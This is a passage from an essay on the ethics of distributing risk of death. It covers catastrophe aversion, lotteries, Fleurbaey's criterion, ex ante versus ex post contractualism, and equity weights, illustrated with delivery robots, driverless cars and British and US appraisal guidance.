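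The result is easy to derive for two people. Ann dies with probability p and Bob with probability q, independently of each other, and the sum p + q is fixed. Let d(1) be the disvalue of one death and d(2) the disvalue of two. Both die with probability pq. Exactly one dies with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is p + q − 2pq. The expected disvalue is therefore

d(1)(p + q − 2pq) + d(2)pq = d(1)(p + q) + pq[d(2) − 2d(1)]

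The first term on the right is fixed, so only the second depends on how the planner divides the risk. For a fixed sum, pq is largest when p and q are equal. A planner who prefers equal risks must therefore want pq to be large, which requires the square bracket to be negative:

d(2) < 2d(1)

Catastrophe aversion is the opposite condition, that two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one.

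For example, suppose the planner can expose either Ann alone to a 20% risk of death or Ann and Bob to 10% each. Expected deaths are 0.2 in both cases. If Ann bears all the risk, there is a 20% chance that one person dies and no chance that both do. If the planner splits the risk equally, there is an 18% chance that exactly one person dies and a 1% chance that both do. With d(1) = 1 and d(2) = 4, which corresponds to the Dutch FN line with α = 2, splitting the risk raises the expected disvalue from 0.20 to 0.22. With d(2) = 1.5, it lowers the expected disvalue to 0.195.

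Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove the same result for any number of people. If everyone's risks are independent before and after, transferring some risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one, without reversing their order, spreads out the distribution of deaths around the same average. Moving from policy A to policy C is a series of such transfers, and it raises the probability of two or more deaths from 0 to 0.46%.

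The conflict between equalizing chances and avoiding multiple deaths is certain but often slight. If Ann alone faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, the British limit for the public, dividing it equally with Bob creates a 1 in 400 million chance that both die. Even if two deaths are four times as bad as one, this increases the expected disvalue by only 0.005%. A planner who cares at all about equal chances would probably accept that increase.

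### When risks are linked

Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent and that the planner considers only the number of deaths. Neither assumption is safe. Bernard and colleagues drop the independence assumption in an example with eight equally likely states of the world. Ann's risk starts at 1/2 and Bob's at 1/4, and transferring 1/8 from Ann to Bob gives each of them a risk of 3/8.

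| | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer, independent risks | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| After, if they never die together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
| After, if they sometimes die together | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| After, if they always die together | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

The transfer makes their chances equal in all three cases, but its effect on the danger of two deaths depends on how it changes the correlation between their risks. Bernard and colleagues calculate a critical correlation for any such transfer. The distribution of deaths becomes more catastrophic only if the new correlation is above this critical value.

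Policy B takes advantage of this by using a lottery, which links people's risks negatively because if it picks Ann it cannot also pick Bob. Everyone has an equal chance of dying, and at most one person can die. Rheinberger and Treich quote a 1990 conclusion by Lichtenstein and colleagues that a planner can achieve only one of three goals: minimising deaths, distributing risk equitably and avoiding catastrophes. This is too pessimistic if a lottery is available, because B distributes risk equitably and avoids catastrophes without raising expected deaths.

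Technology can easily shift the correlation in the other direction. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system that narrows the gap in risk between good and bad drivers. A bug in its software might also make every car crash on the same day. The system would then increase both equality and the danger of a catastrophe, for a reason unrelated to Keeney's formula.

Testing risks in pairs can miss such links. In another example by Bernard and colleagues, Ann's risk falls from 3/4 to 1/2 and Bob's rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while a third person's stays at 1/2. Every pair of risks is uncorrelated before and after the transfer, but the probability that all three die falls from 1/8 to zero. It would have risen if the risks had been fully independent. A designer who checked a fleet's risks two people at a time and found no correlation would still not know how likely the largest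 accidents were.

### Letting chances count directly

The other assumption is that only the number of deaths matters, which rules out favouring B over A. The designer can instead add a term for people's chances. Sarin (1985) does this in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, which ranks the alternatives by combining the number of deaths with measures of ex ante and ex post equity.

A simple version adds the squares of everyone's risks, p₁² + … + pₙ², and multiplies the sum by a constant k. The sum is 0.01 under A and 0.0001 under B, C and D. Suppose the designer is also strongly averse to catastrophe and adds an expected disvalue, with N deaths counting as N². The totals are 0.1 + 0.01k for A, 0.1 + 0.0001k for B, 0.11 + 0.0001k for C and 10 + 0.0001k for D. B has the lowest total for any positive k, so a planner who values equal chances and dislikes large accidents can consistently choose it.

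Such a planner gives up a rationality condition called dominance. In Fleurbaey's version, a planner must not prefer a policy that is certain to lead to a worse result than another. Suppose the planner sets k at 2 and can replace policy A with a lottery whose loser faces an 11% risk instead of 10%. The lottery scores about 0.110 and A scores 0.120, so the planner chooses the lottery. But whoever loses the draw is in more danger than the named person would have been under A, and the other 99 people are no safer than the 99 others would have been under A.

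Fleurbaey makes the objection with two equally likely climate change scenarios. In one, cold regions gain and hot regions suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. The final distribution is much worse than today's in both. If everyone's expected utility is no lower than before, the change is harmless under a rule based only on expectations, even though it is certain to do harm.

That example is persuasive, but choosing the 11% lottery is less clearly irrational. Many people would accept a slightly higher total risk to avoid singling somebody out. If they also agree with Broome that losing a fair draw is a better outcome than being singled out, they haven't violated dominance. The disagreement is about what the description of an outcome should include.

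Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* argues for the modest principle that, other things being equal, it is better to increase the survival chance of the person who is more likely to die. Theories that apply a concern for the badly off only to final outcomes cannot accommodate even this principle.

### Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey's own solution, published in its final form in 2010, evaluates each possible final distribution before taking the average over chances. For each distribution, the planner finds the level of utility that would be equally good if everybody had it. This is the equally distributed equivalent. One formula for it is

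e(u) = φ⁻¹( [φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n )

where φ is an increasing function that curves downwards, such as the square root. If Ann has 4 and Bob has 0, the average of the square roots is 1, and squaring it gives 1. The distribution (4, 0) is therefore only as good as (1, 1), although its average utility is 2. The planner then chooses the policy with the highest expected value of e.

Suppose each of the hundred people has utility 1 if they live and 0 if they die. If one person dies, the square root gives an equivalent of 0.99², or 0.9801, which is a loss of 0.0199. Multiplying the loss by 100 converts it to a number of deaths. One person dying alone then counts as 1.99 deaths, while all hundred dying together count as 100.

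| Lower is better | A: named person | B: lottery | C: independent | D: all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected square of the number of deaths | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10 |
| Sum of squared risks | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, as deaths | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.1989 | 0.1 |

Fleurbaey's criterion ranks D first, by a wide margin. It ranks C slightly ahead of A, as Keeney's result suggests it would, because it counts two deaths as less than twice as bad as one. But it ranks A and B equally, so it does not reflect a preference for a fair draw.

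Fleurbaey defends the preference for D. He argues that if everyone is certain to share the same fate, the population is like one person taking a risk, and the planner should respect what all its members want for themselves. He thinks catastrophes seem especially bad only because people imagine them endangering later generations, whom the calculation should already include. He finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is worse than one that will probably kill nobody.

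The criterion gives up the ex ante Pareto principle. Suppose D's risk rose by half, so that all hundred people died with probability 0.15%. Its score would be 0.15, still better than B's 0.199, although every person would be safer under B. Fleurbaey replies that people's preferences before the event rest on ignorance. A fully informed observer would know who was going to die under B, and that person would prefer another option. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, develop the same argument. But the observer would also know whether D was going to kill everybody, and if it was, 99 people would prefer B even if B was going to kill somebody. The appeal to full information doesn't by itself justify making all hundred people less safe.

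Fleurbaey's criterion also violates separability, the principle that a risk can be evaluated without considering people it does not affect. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 2, and Ann can take a gamble that leaves her with 4 or 0 with equal probability. Her expected utility stays at 2. If she were alone, the criterion would rank taking the gamble and declining it equally. With Bob present, the gamble lowers the expected equivalent from 2 to about 1.71, so the planner should object to it, even though it does not affect Bob.

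This is a practical problem for an agent because the ranking of D depends on treating the hundred people as the whole population. If they are part of a city of a million, killing them all leaves 999,900 others alive, so the outcome is no longer equal. A and D then both score almost exactly 0.2, and D loses its large advantage. A designer could reverse some decisions just by changing which bystanders the calculation includes.

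Fleurbaey admits that separability is a serious challenge, because past generations are also unaffected and it seems odd to consider the utilities of the dead. He proves that the problem has no easy solution. Suppose the planner respects dominance and lets any group take a risk that its members share equally, provided that they all expect to gain and nobody else is affected. The planner must then go back to a weighted sum of expected utilities, with no aversion to inequality. Fleurbaey replies that people do worry about future generations falling below the living standards of their ancestors, so considering the past may be less strange than it looks.

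### Levelling down

If equality is good in itself, a change in which the better off lose something and nobody gains seems to be an improvement in one respect. Most people think such a change isn't better in any respect. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

An objective that penalises inequality directly would give an agent a reason to level down, making some people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose the residents of one street each face a yearly risk p of 1 in 10,000 from delivery robots, and the residents of another face a risk q of 1 in 100,000. If the designer adds a penalty proportional to (p − q)², the agent can reduce it by driving carelessly past the safer houses. Penalising unequal outcomes is worse, because after one death in a group of 100, the agent could make everyone equal by killing the other 99.

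Parfit's answer was to give priority to the worse off, so that a benefit matters more if its recipient is badly off, regardless of how others are doing. Replacing (p − q)² with p² + q² applies this priority to chances. The agent still gains more by reducing the larger risk, but any increase in the smaller one now makes its score worse. Fleurbaey's criterion also avoids levelling down final results, because the equivalent always falls when somebody loses and nobody gains. However, it allows something similar in people's chances, as when it ranks the more dangerous version of D above B.

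Giving priority to the worse off makes less difference if the planner applies it to final results and death is the only harm. Everyone who dies then has the same low utility and everyone who survives has the same high one, so each death lowers the total by the same amount. Rheinberger and Treich confirm this with a two-person example, in which applying priority to final results gives the same ranking as adding up utilities. Priority would matter more if the planner counted injuries, or how long each person had already lived.

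### What people prefer in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich also review surveys in which people take the role of a planner whose decisions may lead to deaths. Their table lists 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. They classify 13 as evidence of catastrophe acceptance, 3 as evidence of catastrophe aversion and 3 as mixed. Catastrophe acceptance means preferring the more spread-out distribution of possible death tolls.

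Hammerton and colleagues (1982) tested Keeney's conflict directly in an early survey, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They asked whether it was better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain or to expose each of the 100 to an independent 1% risk of death. The second option carries a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question in the late 1980s, 42 of their 53 participants chose the independent risks.

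Keller and Sarin also described an island where 100 people might catch a fatal disease and there was not enough serum to protect them all. Participants could give everyone a low dose, leaving each person with a 10% risk of death, or give the whole supply to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Ten deaths were expected either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose to treat everyone alike.

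Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference participants are unlikely to have noticed. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's preferences almost perfectly. The result is much better evidence that people want equal chances than that they are willing to accept catastrophes.

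Surveys about the size of accidents avoid this problem. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people in 1995 about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When allocating a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents. In a 2010 study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that disvalue rose with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84. On that estimate, an accident that kills 100 people is about 48 times as bad as one that kills one person.

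Officials may think differently from the public. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among French public administrators in 1991, but they asked only 22, all responsible for local safety. In a Swedish traffic survey from 2012, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. About 40% of the administrators in that survey agreed, another 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, and the rest had no preference.

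The type of hazard also seems to matter. A 2006 survey about nuclear power found catastrophe aversion, whereas Rheinberger's study of roads found the reverse. His participants afterwards blamed the planner for many small accidents but tended to attribute a rare large one to chance. A fleet-wide software fault would cause a rare large accident with an obvious culprit, so we can't infer much from either result about how people would judge it.

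Answers also change with the wording of the question. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When they described the results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When they described the same results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001 and added a version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, in which 43% chose the certain result. A designer who based d(2) on public opinion would have to choose a wording, and that choice could determine whether d(2) was above or below 2d(1).

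Experiments with money avoid hypothetical questions, though nobody's life is at stake. In several studies where one player decided how to divide the chances of a payment, a significant share of participants preferred equal chances. Brock and colleagues found in 2013 that concern for chances alone could not explain their participants' choices, and neither could concern for final results alone. Many people seem to care about both, as a designer would have to in order to prefer B to both A and D.

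## Justifying a risk to each person who bears it

A planner who adds a term for equal chances still combines everyone's risks into one score, so enough small gains for other people can outweigh a large danger to one person. Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), does not allow this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject". Whoever imposes a risk must therefore be able to justify it to each person who bears it.

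### Comparing complaints one at a time

People object to a principle on their own behalf, and the strength of a complaint depends mainly on what that person stands to lose. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else more. Contractualists compare complaints in pairs and never add them up. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and preventing many mild headaches. A utilitarian would let Ann die if there were enough headaches, but a contractualist would save her however many there were. The usual reason for not adding complaints is that no one person suffers the total, just as neither of two people with toothaches feels twice the pain.

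Scanlon's test uses standpoints, which are the reasons that people in a certain position, such as living under a flight path, generally have. It does not require anyone's actual agreement, and an unreasonable refusal does not count, so it avoids the veto that makes actual consent so hard to require.

### Two ways to measure a complaint about risk

Hardly any act is certain to harm a particular person. Fried (2012) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even someone who aims a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger might have forgotten to load it. Contractualists must therefore decide how strong a complaint a person has about a mere risk of harm.

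The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man called Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city with cars until a blameless driver kills him. On the ex post view, a person's complaint is as large as the harm they finally suffer, so Bob's complaint outweighs the inconvenience that a ban on driving would cause any one person. Somebody in a large city is virtually certain to end up in Bob's position, so the view implies that driving is wrong, along with almost every other useful activity.

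On the ex ante view, each person's complaint is the harm multiplied by its probability. If death is a loss of 10 units, a one in a million risk of death gives a complaint of 0.00001 units. Each complaint is the same whether the activity exposes ten people or a billion, although about 1,000 of the billion would die. Complaints are compared one at a time and not added together. A single traveller who would lose 0.001 units from a ban therefore has a stronger complaint than anyone exposed to the risk.

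James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents a dilemma. The ex post view conflicts with common sense about public policy, but it is unclear how the ex ante view differs from cost-benefit analysis. The ex ante view and cost-benefit analysis coincide when everyone is in the same position. If each of n people gains b and has a probability p of losing h, the activity is good for each person when b > ph, and the expected total gain n(b − ph) is positive under the same condition. They can differ only when some people bear more risk or get less benefit than others. Fried argues more generally that many contractualist principles are in effect aggregative, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risks.

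### Frick's argument from a single child

Scanlon originally held the ex post view. He later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the main defence of the ex ante view. In Frick's central example, as Rüger describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

| | Result | Expected deaths | Expected utility per child |
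|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | 0 | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has an independent 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 children, known by their genotype, die and the rest are unharmed | 1,000 | 0 for the 1,000, 10 for the rest |

The utilities come from Rüger, who assigns 10 to a life in full health and 0 to death. Frick argues for Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 in four steps.

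1. If Ann were the only child, we should give her Vaccine 2, because it is better for her in expectation.
2. Every other child has the same options and the same odds as Ann.
3. The choice for a million children is just a million single-child choices made together.
4. So Vaccine 2 is in every child's interest beforehand, and we can justify it to each of them, including those who die.

Step 1 doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, since it holds whenever life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99. Ex post contractualists should question step 3. With one child there is a 0.1% chance that somebody dies, but with a million at least one death is practically certain. Frick thinks this makes no difference, because no child's own prospects have got worse.

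Vaccine 3 fails the same test. A doomed child would have a utility of 8 with Vaccine 1 and 0 with Vaccine 3, and so has a complaint of 8 against Vaccine 3. Each of the other children has a complaint of only 2 against Vaccine 1. The ex ante view therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. The ex post view ranks Vaccine 1 first and probably treats the other two alike. Frick considers it a mistake to treat them alike, because we know who will die with Vaccine 3 but only that someone will die with Vaccine 2.

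### Victims nobody can name

Sophia Reibetanz defended the ex post view in 1998. She argued that if we know a principle will affect someone in a certain way, that person's complaint should reflect "the full magnitude of the harm or benefit", even if we cannot yet identify them. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes this as a standard statement of the position.

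In Reibetanz's example, 100 people work in a field with one unexploded mine. Only Z can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. If Z refuses, exactly one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Suppose pneumonia counts as 1. The ex ante view discounts each worker's complaint by the 1% chance of injury, which makes it 0.1, less than Z's complaint of 1, so Z may refuse. On the ex post view, the injured worker's complaint is 10, so Z must disarm the mine. The ex post answer seems better to most people, since Z's refusal is certain to leave somebody much worse off than Z would have been.

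Rüger makes a similar point by changing Vaccine 3. Suppose we tested all the children and found that exactly 1,000 had the fatal genotype, but the computer lost the results before anyone read the names. Each child's expected utility is now 9.99, the same as with Vaccine 2, so the ex ante view permits a vaccine it would have forbidden if the computer had worked. The same number of children are doomed either way, and Rüger sees no reason why losing their names should matter.

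He then describes a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. If the villain fires at the one box made of ordinary glass, the hostage inside will die. If he fires at the other 25, which are made of heavy glass, splinters will disfigure those hostages and reduce their utility from 10 to 9.5. You must choose where he fires, or he will kill everyone. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected utility of 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. The ex ante view then requires you to let one hostage die to spare the others a fairly minor injury.

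Which option the ex ante view favours depends on the number of hostages. With 21, the two options are equally good for everyone, and with any more the view favours the death. Rüger considers this the kind of aggregation that contractualism was supposed to avoid. Frick calls it counting the numbers without aggregating, because the number matters only because it affects each person's odds.

Frick's description seems accurate, and every hostage would ask you to choose the single shot. That makes the example less damaging than Rüger suggests, since saving the person in the ordinary box means overruling all 26 hostages, including the one you save. But their agreement depends on the opaque glass. The dispute is about whether odds that exist only because of ignorance can justify a death.

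Steuwer, in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, takes a middle position that discounts a person's complaint for objective chance but not for ignorance of who the victim will be. This would let us treat a vaccine that harms people truly at random differently from one whose victims could have been identified from test results that were lost. It would create a problem for a robot that draws lots, because ordinary software generates "random" numbers from a starting value that already determines who will lose.

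### What the victim is owed afterwards

Endörfer objects that the ex ante view is callous towards people who get hurt. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. Full compensation for an injury costs $500,000. The airlines could pay this to each victim, or pay each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so a risk-neutral person has no ex ante reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment were $1, they would prefer the second.

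People usually dislike risk, which is a reason to prefer payment after an injury. Endörfer replies that a larger advance payment, such as $10,000, would overcome this dislike, and that contractualists cannot object to its total cost because they compare burdens one person at a time. However, paying $10,000 to ten million people costs $100 billion. Even if 100 million travellers shared the bill, each would owe $1,000 and could reasonably object, since compensating the expected ten victims would cost each traveller only about 5 cents. Endörfer's point might still hold for a smaller payment.

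Compensation also makes the ex post view less restrictive. If money fully makes up for Jeb's injury, his complaint is no longer strong enough to justify grounding every aircraft. Compensation doesn't help when the harm is death.

### Acts that pass as a whole but fail in stages

A policy can be acceptable in advance and still require an act that seems wrong when the time comes. The philosopher Frances Kamm compares two policies for ambulances. The first lets them speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The second forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see when the delay would kill the five patients on board. Both save five people for each one killed, and both could improve every resident's chance of survival, as judged in advance. Many people accept the first policy but reject the second.

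This is because the pedestrian's risk is tiny when the city adopts the policy, but her death is nearly certain when the driver decides whether to brake. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) describes Frick's "decomposition test" for acts with several stages as based on how risk falls on people at the moment of choice, regardless of how it was distributed before.

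Under this test, the agent may hold the lottery in policy B but may not act on the result. After the draw, it must decide whether to expose the loser, who is now in the same position as the named person under A. We could reply, as defenders of Diamond's coin toss do, that the loser has already had a fair chance. But then the ambulance driver could give the pedestrian the same reply.

### Applying both views to the four policies

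If each policy counts as a single choice, the ex ante view rules out A and treats B, C and D alike. The named person under A has a complaint of 1 unit, 10% of the loss from death, while everyone under the other policies has a complaint of 0.01 units. A is clearly wrong if the alternative is a slightly slower delivery. A cap on individual risk would separate A from the others in the same way, but contractualists compare each risk with what other people would lose by avoiding it. On the ex ante view, D is not objectionable as such, because nobody's complaint gets stronger when 99 other people die too.

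On the ex post view, we consider the complaint of the eventual victim. Under A, she could object that the agent put all the risk on her. Under B, she lost a fair draw, and under C and D, she faced the same risk as everybody else. These differences might affect whether she was treated fairly, but in each case she died so that someone could save a few minutes. If only the size of the loss matters, she has the same complaint under all four policies.

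The view also needs a rule for when a death is foreseeable enough to count in full. Endörfer suggests that a harm is foreseeable when each of n people has a risk of about 1/n, which he equates with near-certainty that somebody will suffer it. These standards differ, because if 100 people each have an independent 1% risk of dying, the chance of at least one death is only 63%.

None of the four policies meets either standard in one town, but a principle normally covers many cases. If 100 towns adopt the same policy, ten deaths are expected under each. The chance that at least one person dies is over 99.99% under A, B and C, but 9.5% under D. An ex post contractualist with a strict threshold would forbid A, B and C and might permit D, which can kill all hundred people in a town at once. Rüger's proposal also favors D, since he thinks contractualists should consider the probability that someone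 is harmed.

The number of victims therefore has to count somehow. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, but this doesn't tell us how to compare a high chance of one death with a low chance of a hundred. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that the most popular versions of both views are wrong about small risks of harm to large numbers of people. He works with partial aggregation, the view that many fairly serious harms can outweigh a more serious one but no number of trivial harms can.

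### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is a particular person we know to be in danger when we decide. A statistical victim is someone we expect to be harmed, without knowing who it will be. Many people care more about saving identified victims, and Frick argues that they are often right to. In his example, a trapped miner called Jones will die without a costly rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other workers, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%.

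The safety measures would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones instead. Jones would otherwise certainly die, while the measures would lower each other person's risk of death by only two percentage points, so his complaint is 50 times as strong as any one of theirs. Rüger adds that an ex post contractualist might also rescue Jones, because the measures have only about a 60% chance of saving at least two people.

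*Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, also by Frick, applies the question to health policy, where treating people who already have AIDS may save fewer lives than preventing new infections. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that the ex ante view fits common intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

The difficulty is that Jones's claim outweighs any number of smaller ones. If the mine has 1,000 other workers, rescuing him would result in 20 expected deaths, and Frick agrees that at some point the ex ante view "goes too far". He would then appeal to other principles, such as concern for the total loss of life. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could do the same in their own hard cases. He also doubts that contractualism is worth much as a theory if it falls back on utilitarian considerations whenever its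 implications are unwelcome.

Zameska defends a kind of priority for identified people within the ex post view. Suppose you must either pull the trigger of a revolver that is pointed at a person and has one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Each option has a one in six chance of killing one person. Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, because you owe justification only to actual people. If you pulled the trigger and the box turned out to be empty, you would have endangered an actual person to protect nobody.

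This argument relies on the facts about who is in the box but not on where the bullet is. If someone is in the box and the chamber is empty, destroying the box kills them, when pulling the trigger would have harmed no one. Zameska answers that not knowing whether a person exists is a more basic kind of uncertainty than not knowing what will happen to them. This difference matters only if avoiding an unjustifiable choice is more important than avoiding a death. The view also seems to imply that you should destroy a box with a one in six chance of containing 100 people. Zameska acknowledges this, but attributes it to the fact that contractualism generally does not add up complaints.

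For an automated car, the revolver might correspond to a cyclist in plain view and the box to a parked van that may be hiding a child. If swerving away from the cyclist would put a possible child at equal risk, Zameska's argument favours the cyclist. The car's designer might reasonably hesitate to adopt a rule that makes people safer just because a camera can see them.

### When data reveal the victim

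The difference between identified and statistical victims is especially unstable for an autonomous agent, because it may learn a great deal in the seconds before it acts. Suppose a delivery robot knows only that 100 people use a street and that its route gives each of them a 0.1% risk of death. Location data then show that one deaf resident walks her dog there at that hour, which raises her estimated risk to almost 10% and lowers everyone else's to nearly zero. The expected number of deaths is unchanged, but on the ex ante view the route is no longer permissible.

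Frick discusses a vaccine for which an expensive test could identify the children who would die. He thinks we may skip the test, because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to learn about each child. That defence gets weaker as sensors get cheaper, and it does not help a company that already has the data. A designer could also keep every complaint small by choosing not to find out who is in danger. To prevent this, the ex ante view needs a duty to find out when doing so is cheap.

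Changing the decision every time we learn a victim's name would cause a different problem. Rüger imagines two vaccines that each doom 1,000 unknown children, but not the same ones. We choose the first, and then the computer recovers the names of its victims. Switching to the second vaccine would save them only by dooming children whose names we still don't know. A robot that changed its route whenever it identified a victim would repeatedly shift the danger to people it hadn't identified, and would tend to move it towards streets without cameras and people without phones.

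New information is more useful when it lets the agent reduce a risk without moving it to someone else. If the robot learns that the resident is deaf, it can slow down near her, since she won't hear a warning. Under either view, the robot has a good reason to act on that information.

Standpoints partly solve the rest of the problem. A designer can predict that some streets will have a deaf resident without knowing which ones, and can ask what someone in that position could reasonably reject. The deaf resident's high risk then counts whether or not a sensor detects her. But the designer still has to decide which positions to include. "The person the lottery picks" is also a position, and if it counts, policy B is no easier to justify than policy A. Reibetanz's argument implies that it should count, while Frick's argument from the single child implies that it should not count before the draw.

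## Giving more weight to some people's risks

Contractualists refuse to add up different people's complaints, and a cap on individual risk checks each person separately. A designer who is willing to add can keep the sum and make some people's risks count for more. If pᵢ is person i's probability of death, the agent minimises

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where wᵢ is that person's equity weight. If every weight is 1, the sum is the expected number of deaths. Suppose a driverless car can lower its passenger's risk of death by 3 in a billion by moving closer to a cyclist, whose risk then rises by 2 in a billion. With equal weights the car moves over. If the cyclist's weight is more than one and a half times the passenger's, it stays where it is.

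### Reasons for unequal weights

| Basis of the weight | Who counts for more | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Income or wellbeing | People who are badly off | The same loss matters more to someone who has less |
| Existing risk | People already in danger | Nobody should carry much more danger than others |
| Vulnerability | People without protection | Those who cannot protect themselves deserve more care |
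| Share of the benefit | People who gain little from the activity | Those who get the benefit should bear the danger |
| Responsibility | People who did not create the danger | Those who create a danger should bear it |

These claims can conflict. A cyclist who rides through a red light in front of a driverless taxi has no protection and gains nothing from the taxi, but she is partly responsible for the danger, and the passenger may be poorer than she is.

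A designer who gives extra weight to vulnerable people's risks can easily count their vulnerability twice, because pᵢ already reflects it. If a collision would kill a pedestrian half the time and a passenger one time in a hundred, the pedestrian's pᵢ is fifty times the passenger's. A further weight makes sense only if the designer thinks defenceless people deserve more care than their higher pᵢ implies.

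Hansson requires that each exposed person gain from the system of risks. Weighting people's risks by how much they benefit makes this requirement a matter of degree. The risk to someone who gains nothing counts for more, but that person can still be put in danger if enough other people gain.

Responsibility is probably the hardest basis to apply. A child who chases a ball into the road causes the danger in one sense, but few people would want her death to count for less. A camera also can't reliably show whether an adult who steps off the kerb is careless, confused or ill.

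### Formulas for income and existing risk

The usual income weight is

(reference income / person's income)^η

where η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With η = 1.3, someone on half the reference income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46. Someone on twice the reference income has a weight of about 0.41, and someone on a tenth of it has a weight of about 20.

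To give more weight to people who already face high risk, the designer can use a convex penalty, which grows faster than the risk itself. The simplest is the sum of squared risks, p₁² + … + pₙ², which is 0.01 for policy A and 0.0001 for B, C and D. A small increase in person i's risk raises the sum by about 2pᵢ times the increase, so extra risk to the named person under A counts a hundred times as much as the same extra risk to anyone under the other policies. The sum is the same for C and D, as is any measure computed only from each person's individual risk.

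The sum of squared risks also cannot replace expected deaths in an agent's objective. If an agent exposes a million people to a 1 in a million risk of death each, one death is expected and the sum of squares is 0.000001. If it exposes one person to a 1% risk, only 0.01 deaths are expected, but the sum of squares is 0.0001. An agent that minimised squared risks alone would choose the first option, even though it has a hundred times as many expected deaths.

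The designer can avoid this by adding the two together:

(p₁ + … + pₙ) + k(p₁² + … + pₙ²)

The weight on a small change in person i's risk is then 1 + 2kpᵢ. With k = 50, the weight is 2 for someone facing a 1% risk and 1.01 for someone facing a risk of 1 in 10,000. To raise the second weight to 2, the designer would need k = 5,000. If k were above 10,000, the agent would again prefer the million small risks to the single large one. HSE's sliding ratio of cost to benefit had a similar effect.

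### Official practice in Britain and the United States

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending and regulation, gives the income formula with η = 1.3. The reference income is the national median, and analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. If a scheme gives £1,000 to a group on half the median, the weighted benefit is about £2,460. Analysts must show weighted results beside unweighted ones, so that ministers can see how much the weights change the results.

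Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the new edition's stronger encouragement to use weights where they are relevant. In May 2026 the government also published the Department for Transport's research paper *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, which considers how benefits pass from one market into another. For example, a new bus route through a poor district might mostly benefit landlords if rents rise.

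The Treasury's formula applies to changes in income. For risks to life, the Green Book uses one value based on a population average, so the official weights do not make a poor person's death count for more than a rich person's.

American practice changed twice in under two years. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, publishes Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis of rules. The 2023 edition let agencies use the same kind of income weight, with η = 1.4. Equitable Growth (2023), a Washington research organisation, had called this option the most important of the improvements it praised in the draft. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, OMB issued the final text on 9 November 2023 and applied it to proposed rules from 1 March 2024.

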